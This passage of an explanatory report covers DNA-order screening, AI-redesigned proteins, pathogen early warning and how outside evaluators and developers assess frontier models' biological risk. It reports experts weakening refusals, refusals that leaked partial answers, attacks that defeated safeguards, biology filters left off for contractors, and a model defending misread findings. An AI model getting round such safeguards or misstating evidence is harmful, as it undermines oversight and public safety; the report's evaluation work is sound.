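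These scores probably overstate how well the industry screens orders, because companies volunteer for the test and know when they are taking it. NIST got closer to everyday conditions in 2025, when it ordered fragments of viral genomes that it needed to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. It followed twelve orders from placement to delivery or cancellation. For nine, the company asked NIST for at least some further information. Three went through with no follow-up, and NIST's explanations range from a company not screening the order to a company noticing the hazard but recognizing NIST as a legitimate customer. Recognizing a legitimate customer is good practice, so those three orders weren't necessarily screening failures, and nine out of twelve isn't a success rate. The exercise also can't show how companies would treat an unfamiliar customer, because NIST is a well-known government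 laboratory.

### Microsoft's study of AI-redesigned proteins

Sequence comparison works only if an order resembles something in the database. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing a case study for a workshop began to examine whether AI could weaken that defense. Scientists use AI protein-design software to make new medicines, but it can also propose altered versions of a dangerous protein.

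Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) did this work on computers. They reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, that screening software could not reliably detect these redesigned versions. The team then worked with the makers of screening tools to develop and deploy updated algorithms, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the original.

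Microsoft borrowed its disclosure procedure from cybersecurity, where people who find a serious flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. *When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes ten months of confidential work with DNA makers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. The team published only after companies had widely adopted the patches. The patches improved a defense already in use, which most projects in this field can't yet claim to have done.

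The danger of the flaw depends on whether the redesigned proteins would have worked. Microsoft, NIST and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience tested this in the laboratory, using safe proteins as stand-ins. Designs with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their function, so an attacker could not have relied on the versions of the software the team tested. Newer design software may do better, and NIST has shown that it can help measure such progress quickly. NIST and two partners produced activity data on about 40,000 AI-generated enzyme variants in just over two months.

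The patches also don't solve the harder problem of predicting which newly created proteins could be dangerous, which a scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre called a significant challenge. Fourth Eon, a startup that Sentinel Bio funds and OpenAI also supports, is working on this problem with software that estimates what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles. The idea is promising, but neither Sentinel Bio's staff nor OpenAI gives error rates when describing it.

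### Sharing the sensitive data

Other researchers need the study's data and code to check the results and improve their own tools, but an attacker might also find them useful. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted to publish everything so that researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted to withhold more.

Microsoft chose to have IBBIS manage access to the material. IBBIS sorts it into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access give their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk has passed, and a trusted successor will take over if IBBIS closes.

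Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the sharing program permanently, so IBBIS doesn't have to ask Microsoft for money every year. This makes the arrangement one of the more secure between a technology company and an outside group. The endowment does not solve Commec's budget problem.

### Why coverage matters more than better software

In *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), Microsoft describes most screening as voluntary and uneven. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. China has 33% of them, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%, so laws in those three places could cover more than two-thirds of these companies.

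Sentinel Bio's staff worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to model how much screening reduces risk as more companies adopt it. They found little benefit at low coverage and rapid improvement once coverage passes 50% to 60%. Their goal is 80% by 2030, though they say nothing special happens at that exact figure. The argument depends partly on deterrence, because an attacker who might trigger an investigation may decide not to try. They compare screening with a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is helpful but generous to screening, because car thieves are numerous and mostly want money, while the rare person who wants to cause a pandemic may care less about getting caught.

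Governments have started to act on DNA screening. A 2024 US framework told scientists with federal grants to buy DNA only from companies that screen, but it let those companies attest to their own compliance. An executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced, but the White House had not released a new version by June 2026. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory and add independent checks and penalties. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would also require screening. In Britain, a cost-benefit analysis estimated that a mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, although such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a pandemic.

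Some laboratories now have benchtop machines that print DNA, and these need screening built in. Three manufacturers have approached IBBIS about Commec because it works without an internet connection. Screening would be much easier to add before thousands of these machines are in use.

### Early warning from wastewater and nasal swabs

DNA screening doesn't stop natural outbreaks and will miss some deliberate ones, so early-warning systems look for infections that have already begun to spread. Most medical tests can't detect a new pathogen. A PCR test, for example, finds only the virus it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens without being designed for a specific one.

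SecureBio analyzes wastewater and nasal swabs. Technicians extract the genetic material and convert any RNA into DNA, because many viruses have RNA genomes and most sequencing machines read DNA. The machine produces millions or billions of short sequences, called reads. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms, sets aside those from humans and bacteria, and searches the rest for anything unusual.

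The simplest warning sign is a read from a known pathogen that shouldn't be circulating. Software can also flag a read that joins genetic material from sources that don't normally occur together, which may indicate engineering. A completely unfamiliar sequence is harder to judge from one sample, but if it becomes steadily more common over several weeks, it might belong to something that is spreading. All of these signs can have innocent explanations, such as a contaminated sample, a database error or a harmless engineered virus from a laboratory, so experts have to check the cases that SecureBio's AI tool passes on.

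Wastewater sampling covers a whole district without needing volunteers, but a respiratory virus may account for very little of the genetic material in the samples. If, hypothetically, one read in ten million came from a new virus, a laboratory that sequenced ten million reads would find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. A billion reads would contain about 100 but would cost far more. SecureBio's problem with the price of consumables, mentioned earlier, therefore affects how rare a virus it can detect.

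A nasal swab contains a much higher share of respiratory virus than wastewater does, so it gives a clearer signal, but it covers only one person while wastewater covers many. If 1% of a city is infected and a laboratory pools 200 randomly chosen swabs, the pool has an 87% chance of including at least one infected person. If only 0.1% is infected, the chance is 18%.

The delay before an alarm starts with infection. People take time to begin shedding virus, and enough of them must be infected for a sample to contain the virus. The laboratory then has to collect, transport, prepare, sequence and analyze the sample, and an expert has to review the result. If infections double every four days and the work from collection to review takes eight days, the outbreak will quadruple between sampling and the alarm. If the work took four days, the outbreak would only double. Weekly collection can add as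 many as seven days to the delay, so a faster sequencing machine may help less than more frequent collection.

Laboratories can measure most of these steps separately. But the number of samples a laboratory can process shows only its capacity, not how early it would catch a new pathogen. In a better test, outsiders would add harmless or simulated sequences without telling the analysts, then record what the analysts found and how long they took. Even an early alarm would save lives only if health authorities trusted it enough to act.

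### Sharing warnings about dangerous models

One of OpenAI's policy grants supports the Nuclear Threat Initiative's information-sharing project, which concerns warnings about AI models themselves. If a developer discovers that its model has a dangerous biological ability, other developers and governments may need to know, but secrecy rules, competition law or export controls could prevent the developer from telling them. The project won't detect or block threats itself. Its designers could learn from how the IBBIS system controls who may see sensitive material and in how much detail. Their task is harder because developers also want to keep trade secrets from each other.

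### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 to give defenders access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that the company pays for approved teams to use the model and helps them launch their products. Universities, nonprofits and mission-driven companies anywhere in the world can apply. Suitable projects include modeling epidemics, screening, early detection, and protective measures other than drugs. Selected government bodies in the United States and allied countries can request access separately.

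Fourth Eon is testing the model for analyzing DNA orders and writing detailed threat assessments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether it can help scientists choose better treatment candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add it to a protein-engineering platform. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, also has access. At the launch, these organizations described their plans but did not present results.

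*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) commits OpenAI to pilot projects with experts, shared benchmarks and measurements of real-world impact. It lists metagenomic sequencing as a potential application. The plan also forbids using the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and allows OpenAI to narrow or withdraw a partner's access. Such controls are reasonable for a model that refuses fewer biology questions. But a screening company that builds its product around GPT-Rosalind also needs to know what the model will cost when the sponsorship ends, and whether the company could switch to another model.

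Google DeepMind started a similar effort in July 2026, a "bioresilience" program with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind says it has formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. That figure doesn't show how much help each partner receives.

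### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest of these arrangements is the UK government's £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, announced in October 2026. It allocates £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

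The government's fuller announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, lists what each partner will contribute:

| Partner | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| UK government | £100 million in public money |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
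| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly trusted access to Gemini and specialized science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI company | Biological AI models and expertise |

Only the government's £100 million is clearly money the lab can spend on salaries, equipment and sequencing, so calling it a £300 million laboratory would be misleading. The Treasury describes the companies' £200 million as model credits, but in the fuller announcement, Anthropic's share also includes access and staff time. The wording "up to" means the final value could be lower.

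Trusted access may matter more to the lab than the amount of credits, because biologists could do little with credits for Anthropic's heavily filtered public model. The lab might also struggle to use £200 million in credits while it is still hiring. AI can propose a vaccine, but people still have to make it, test it in animals and run clinical trials.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money too. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a British pattern of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. Independence should help the lab hire specialists and move quickly, but the lab will need close ties to the health agencies that respond to outbreaks. The government has not yet named the lab's scientific advisers or published targets for how much earlier the lab should detect a threat.

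## How outside assessments compare with the developers' own

OpenAI and SecureBio both tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. Both found that it beat the typical expert on SecureBio's virology questions, but it fell short of the expert baseline on two of OpenAI's other sets of laboratory questions. Their accounts of its refusals differ. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings said that the model had stronger guardrails than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, while SecureBio described the model's behavior as consistent with GPT-5.4's.

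Outright contradictions like this are unusual. More often, the developer and the outside assessor test different things, or one leaves out a result that the other considers important. Comparing their assessments is also harder because people use "independent" to describe three different arrangements.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Developers sometimes run tests that outsiders wrote. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 350 virology questions from SecureBio, according to the model's card. Anthropic ran the long virology tasks mentioned earlier, the Virology Capabilities Test and a DNA-screening test on Claude Mythos Preview, according to the web page *SecureBio*. Using an outsider's test makes it harder for a company to give its model an easy one. But the company still decides how much computing time the model gets, how to count refusals and which results to publish.

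In other cases the outsider tests the model. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 using its own methods. A tester who can see the model's raw answers can follow up on anything odd, but depends on the developer for the right version of the model and enough time with it.

An outsider can also review the developer's argument without using the model. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Some of that evidence, such as how many people can use the model with the filters off, can't come from testing the model. Some reviewers see confidential material, while others see only what the company has published.

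A system card that names SecureBio could be referring to any of these. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it used SecureBio's questions and commissioned SecureBio's tests, but it does not describe any outside review of its own reasoning about biology.

### GPT-5.5, tested twice

SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI published its card two weeks later.

| | SecureBio | OpenAI |
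| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions tested | Two checkpoints with the biology filters off | GPT-5.5 and, in some tests, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Question sets | Three on laboratory work, one on rare expert knowledge | Four on laboratory troubleshooting, one on biochemistry |
| Work at a computer | ABC-Bench and ABLE | Picking out proteins that bind a target, designing DNA sequences |
| Expert conversation | Three biologists, about 22 hours | None described |
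| Safeguards | BioTIER, without the filters | Expert attacks on the model and its filters |
| Conclusion | Help for experts planning sophisticated work remains a critical concern | Treat the model as High, like its predecessor |

GPT-5.5 looks very strong on SecureBio's knowledge tests but weak on some of OpenAI's own tests. It scored 32.3% on OpenAI's biochemistry set, up from 31.0% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had decided in advance that only a jump of 30% would call for further investigation. In the DNA-design test, it beat a freely available design method about 14% of the time, against a threshold of 80%. These results are compatible with SecureBio's, because a model can know a great deal about why experiments fail and still be poor at predicting what a new sequence will do.

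OpenAI's protein test is harder to interpret. The model sees five similar candidates and has to identify which ones bind to a target. Only one does, but the model isn't told that. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, using a measure that normally counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Someone who knew that exactly one candidate worked, and simply guessed each time, would solve a problem this way with probability:

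1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

So a person who knew that one extra fact would pass the threshold by guessing at random, while GPT-5.5 almost never succeeded. The most likely explanation is that it kept choosing several candidates at once, since OpenAI had selected all five to look promising. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5% and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero, which also suggests that the format explains much of the result. The result is good evidence that the model accepts candidates that look convincing but fail, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't rank the five. A ranking might be enough for someone able to test the candidates in a laboratory.

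An outside reviewer of OpenAI's argument could have settled this by asking for the individual answers. SecureBio's role was to run its own tests, and its report doesn't discuss OpenAI's tests.

### What the conversations added

The three biologists who talked to the checkpoints had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. SecureBio asked them to explore how readily the models would answer high-risk questions and how extensive the models' dual-use knowledge was.

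In one conversation, an expert gave the later checkpoint a research aim and a list of available samples and asked it to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a completed but unpublished study. It also interpreted two figures from that study correctly, and more completely than GPT-5.4 did. This is only one example, but it tests whether the model would choose the same next step as a working scientist, which a question with a fixed answer can't test.

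The experts also caught the later checkpoint misreading published papers it cited and drawing conclusions they didn't support. It defended these conclusions under further questioning until someone pointed out the mistake, and a novice would probably have believed them.

The experts found that the checkpoints would usually discuss concepts but refuse to give practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited the help a novice could get. An experienced person could supply that detail themselves, so they might still benefit from advice about which research direction to take or where a project was likely to get stuck.

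The experts could weaken some refusals, although the purpose of the exercise wasn't to break the safeguards. Some refusals in the conversations also contained part of the answer, as they had on ABLE. Similarly, on ABC-Bench's screening task, the later checkpoint wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts but typically still submitted a partially correct answer in those attempts.

Two of SecureBio's three experts found it hard to judge the model's knowledge of their own specialties because it refused so many questions. SecureBio tested the model with its filters off but does not mention using a helpful-only version.

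### What OpenAI passed on

OpenAI's summary of this work is fair in some important respects. It reports that the model exceeded all the expert scores, that high refusal rates limited the protein-design results, and that SecureBio hadn't systematically tested the safeguards against determined attack. It also repeats almost word for word SecureBio's most uncomfortable conclusion, which is about help for experts.

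It doesn't mention BioTIER, or that the experts could weaken some refusals and that refusals sometimes contained useful answers. SecureBio's published report also gives little support for the claim about stronger guardrails. The experts saw GPT-5.4 and the later checkpoint redirect questions in similar ways, and on BioTIER the checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. SecureBio drew no conclusion from the BioTIER comparison because GPT-5.4 had its filters on.

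Neither organization explains the difference. OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft or relied on remarks that SecureBio didn't publish. But all the changes make the refusals look better, and nobody could have noticed them if SecureBio hadn't published its own account.

OpenAI discloses in its card that expert attackers, in separate campaigns, got harmful biological answers out of the model itself after sustained effort. According to OpenAI, a classifier identified the relevant attacks, and the final system blocked all the serious ones that testers had found and verified. That result matters more to the public than a weakness in an unfiltered checkpoint, but SecureBio's report can't confirm it because SecureBio tested without the filters.

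The cybersecurity part of the same card shows why outside confirmation is useful. The UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing an attack that defeated the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final system worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. For biology, OpenAI names no outside body that tried to verify the complete system before release. After release, it opened a bounty program for selected researchers to attack the system.

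### Whether the findings could change the decision

OpenAI was already treating its models as High in biology when SecureBio started its assessment, so more expert-level scores could only confirm that rating for GPT-5.5. It was more useful to learn whether the model had come close to Critical, which under OpenAI's framework includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

SecureBio's main concern was about experts, yet OpenAI doesn't explicitly argue that GPT-5.5 is below Critical in biology, as it does for cybersecurity. Readers have to infer this from the low scores on tests such as protein binding. SecureBio didn't conclude that the model was Critical, and its evidence wouldn't justify that. But an outside opinion could have had the most influence on this question, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed SecureBio's concern.

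The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also looked at help for experts, using a checkpoint that refused less. It found no broad increase in capability when it compared GPT-5.5 with a helpful-only GPT-5, a model from August 2025. This finding isn't necessarily more reassuring than SecureBio's conclusion, because the two assessments addressed different questions. If GPT-5 could already help experts, GPT-5.5 could be just as much of a concern without any increase. OpenAI gives the center's conclusion without scores, so outsiders can't tell how large a narrower improvement might have been.

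A few months later, SecureBio reached a firmer conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol than it had about GPT-5.5. It found that the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though a person still had to make up for the model's limited judgment and perspective. Better access probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI again turned off the filters, and this time it also supplied a helpful-only variant, which the biologists used for their conversations.

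SecureBio also qualified the helpful-only variant's record score on the DNA-screening task, noting that the solution was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The score alone would not have shown this. Because SecureBio ran BioTIER after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group, it could measure how refusals worked in the released product, which it could say little about for GPT-5.5.

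### Judging a decision from published evidence

Most people who want to check a developer's conclusion have to work from its public documents. Ho and Berg did this for Epoch AI in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. They asked whether AI companies' tests measured the danger that such protections are meant to address. Their figures on how heavily the companies relied on benchmarks date from then, and several companies have since added new kinds of tests. But by a rough count, five of the seven biology tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 were still sets of questions.

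Outsiders can compare their assessments with the developers' own only if system cards contain enough detail. In 2025, a group of researchers proposed a standard called STREAM to improve how developers report chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers would explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision.

The GPT-5.5 card covers those questions more fully for some tests than for others. For its test of unpublished laboratory protocols, OpenAI gives the number of protocols and questions, describes who wrote them, and explains that its threshold comes from 12 scientists with PhDs. For the attacks on its biology safeguards, OpenAI reports that all the verified attacks were blocked, but not how many there were, how many attackers took part, or how long they worked.

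Outside reviewers critiqued Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 in more detail. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, but objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Much of the evidence came from the judgments of a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one or two could noticeably change the overall impression. The work is also slow and may not keep up with new models. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop automated tests aimed at the hardest steps in making a weapon.

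The reviewers also thought that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on the RNA-design test mentioned earlier. At the price of Anthropic's public Fable 5.1, the model's allowance of a million tokens would have cost $50, while two to three hours of a comparable scientist's time would cost Anthropic $300 to $750. They asked the company to give the model more computing time, or at least to show how its score changed as the allowance grew. The small allowance would matter little if the score leveled off early, but if the score was still rising at a million tokens, the published result would be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

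The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons, though it had given third parties a near-final version to assess other dangers, including autonomous behavior. The omission is hard to defend because the company's own evidence depends so heavily on expert opinion. The reviewers' agreement only partly makes up for it, since they were judging evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

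### Reviews with access to private evidence

The same reviewers suggested that, at a minimum, an outside assessor should see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They said SecureBio's pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report describes how this could work.

In its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. In the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that conclusion in light of newer evidence.

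METR and the Mythos 5.1 reviewers both roughly agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but found that its argument needed more support. A company's conclusion can therefore be true even if the company hasn't adequately shown that it is. The weakness matters even while models stay below the threshold, because the same method could miss a model that crosses it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers a harder test of outside review, because its estimate of the danger from novel weapons is built out of judgments that few people can check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went through the steps. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%. An attempt then has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and if it does, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is used or escapes.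 Multiplying the figures for one group gives:

- at the low end, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000
- at the high end, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500

Mowshowitz quotes totals ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times higher than the figures above, which would be consistent with there being about ten such groups.

Mowshowitz thinks that large states are much more likely to make an attempt than Anthropic assumes, if they believe they can succeed, and that the last figure is too low given the history of accidents. Because the figures are multiplied, doubling just the first and last would raise the top estimate from 2% per decade to 8%. He still considers Anthropic's overall rating of biological risk, "low, but not negligible", reasonable for now. An expert in state weapons programs could improve on both sets of guesses without access to the model.

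### What only the developer could find

According to the same report, Anthropic's biology filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and improve its models, a problem that testing a model would not have revealed. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping that would have exposed the problem.

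Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the gap was still open. It listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections and rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". But the contractors were in effect exempt from the filters, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that CB-1 covers. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low rather than very low.

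SecureBio could have tested Anthropic's public model without error in February and found the filters working. A reviewer of the risk report could have asked which traffic bypassed the filters, but Anthropic says it had not considered these platforms a source of risk, so its answer might well have been sincere but wrong. Finding the gap required knowledge of Anthropic's own systems, and measuring its effects required access to millions of private conversations, which the company would have good reasons not to share.

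Developers can also test every version of a model for as long as they like, whereas SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for a week. In OpenAI's private test of hands-on knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert threshold of 80% with refusals excluded, but GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing time, scored just above it. SecureBio's report has no results for the Pro version.

However, Anthropic's inside knowledge didn't stop the gap from lasting eleven months, and the company's investigation afterward would have benefited from a second opinion. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. The Next Web reports that they found a handful of conversations with possible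 dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the sample was small where a malicious request would have been hardest to notice. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model had flagged in red-teaming, and five of those 378 were malicious, the sample had about a 66% chance of missing all five. A company of Anthropic's size could have read all 378 with modest effort. An outside reviewer could have asked it to, or read them under a confidentiality agreement.

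Outsiders also helped find problems. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained unauthorized access to several of its models. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute finds new attacks on the filters much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods do. Inside knowledge seems to help more with understanding how a company's systems are connected than with thinking like an attacker.

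As a substitute for an outside reader, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft report for misleading statements or omissions. The 24-minute review found the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Someone with only the finished report could not discover problems like these. However, the review was not an outside evaluation, despite the access to internal material, because Anthropic requested it and used its own model.

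The report also changed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers only one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such attackers significant uplift, but maintains that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that admission would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that no model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to revise their rules, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a model is close to triggering them.

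Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but did not use it. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In that review, it could judge the models against both versions of the threshold and ask to see the red-teaming transcripts that nobody has read.

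## How independent the outside researchers are

SecureBio can ask Anthropic for those transcripts, but Anthropic decides whether to share them, whether SecureBio may publish its review and whether to invite SecureBio back. SecureBio also takes fees from some of the companies whose models it tests, and one of its divisions has accepted $17.2 million from the foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. None of this makes SecureBio's findings wrong, but readers have to decide how far to trust an evaluator that depends on developers in these ways.

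### Influence without orders

A developer can influence an evaluator without telling it what to write, most obviously through money. OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on the findings rules out a bonus for favorable results, but the evaluator still knows that OpenAI might hire it again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* compares this to accounting, where Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning consulting fees from Enron.

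A developer can also influence the result by choosing the evaluator, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would rate a model's danger at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. A company that always hires the first will always publish a 3. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong because companies don't select the American and British government institutes, though a company can decline to give them a model. Biology has so few specialists that a developer often chooses only whether to invite anyone.

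In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that companies often define the scope of testing themselves and that nothing obliges them to act on what evaluators find. If the scope is narrow, an honest evaluator's report can be accurate and still miss the main danger. Evaluators also commonly get only a few days with a model because the company wants to release it, or get it only with the safeguards on. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the big developers, treats outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate".

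The hope of future access probably affects evaluators' independence most, because an evaluator that loses access can't do another assessment, whatever the fee. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The head of SecureBio's Detection division considers access a much worse problem than payment, because needing it gives evaluators a reason to talk about companies in ways the companies like. METR and Redwood admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations influenced their report on the Hugging Face incident.

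Developers can also make their own staff afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the fall of 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Either way, one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Evaluators who rely on candid interviews would learn less from frightened staff.

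### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

SecureBio keeps its early-warning work and its model testing in two divisions, Detection and AI. An OpenAI Foundation grant to Detection grew out of a conversation in May 2025 between the division's head and an OpenAI employee who worked on national security policy. When SecureBio staff heard about the conversation, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not building models that help people cause pandemics. The talks continued, and the employee and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba both moved to the OpenAI Foundation, which eventually gave Detection $17.2 million. That is about five times the earlier grant for the same program recorded in Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025).

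SecureBio plans to use the money over a year to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It also wants to sequence 80 billion pairs of reads a week and collect nasal swabs in three more cities. Most of the time saved should come from better transport, automated sample preparation and faster data processing, rather than new science. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold in fourteen days but only 1.7-fold in three, so the alarm would come when the outbreak was about a seventh of the size it would reach with the current delay.

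The Foundation and SecureBio agreed on several protections for the AI division:

- SecureBio keeps the money in a separate account and may spend it only on Detection.
- The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and goals.
- Detection staff don't review the AI division's reports before publication.
- The grant puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say.

These are real protections, and the Foundation wanted to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough. But both divisions belong to the same nonprofit and share its reputation, and the leaders of the AI division knew about the grant while they were assessing OpenAI's model. Hiding the grant from them would have been difficult in a small organization and pointless once the Foundation announced it.

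The separation also doesn't apply to a smaller, more direct payment. OpenAI, the company, covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5, and that money supported the people who wrote the report. SecureBio has not published the amount, which was presumably far below $17.2 million. Even a small fee to the people writing a report could matter more to their independence than a large grant to a colleague.

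### What the GPT-5.5 report can and cannot show

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, probably the most delicate moment for the grant. The Foundation had been encouraging for months but had not decided whether to award it. The AI division published its report anyway, including the finding that some of the model's apparent refusals contained usable answers. The head of Detection considers this the best evidence that the grant did not influence the evaluators.

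The strength of this evidence depends on what kind of influence a reader suspects. To use invented numbers, an evaluator under no influence might publish such a finding 90% of the time, and one that suppressed bad news to win a grant might do so 5% of the time. If a reader first thought the two equally likely, the report should make them about 95% confident that SecureBio wasn't suppressing bad news. But an evaluator that had only become slightly gentler might still publish the finding 70% of the time. If the reader first thought that equally likely as no influence, the report should raise their confidence that there was no influence from 50% to only about 56%.

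The report is good evidence against crude suppression but very weak evidence against gradual leniency, which is what SecureBio says it worries about. Without being asked, an evaluator might choose a milder adjective, accept a company's explanation a little sooner or move an awkward result further down the page.

The body of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report describes refusals that contained answers, but the opening summary, which is all that many people read, does not. A reader who doubts SecureBio's independence could point to this omission. The summary calls the refusals in its experts' conversations "relatively robust", adds that different wording could weaken them, and mentions the refusals on the protein-design tasks only as a limit on the analysis. There are innocent explanations. OpenAI had switched the filters off, so the weakness concerned one layer of protection, and the summary had many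 tests to cover. It also ends with a serious warning about help for experts.

One report can't show whether the fee and the pending grant affected what SecureBio wrote, because nobody knows what it would have written without them. Outsiders could look for an effect by comparing how SecureBio describes similar results in paid and unpaid work. They would need many more reports than exist now, and companies that pay may differ from those that don't. A quicker check would be to give several biologists the raw results with the developer's name removed and ask them to write the summary.

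SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives evidence both for and against the organization's independence. SecureBio published an unfavorable comparison, showing that the model refused high-risk prompts much less often than the best models did. It also thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it looked forward to more work with developers. Those remarks are ordinary courtesy, but SecureBio needs developers to keep inviting it to evaluate their models.

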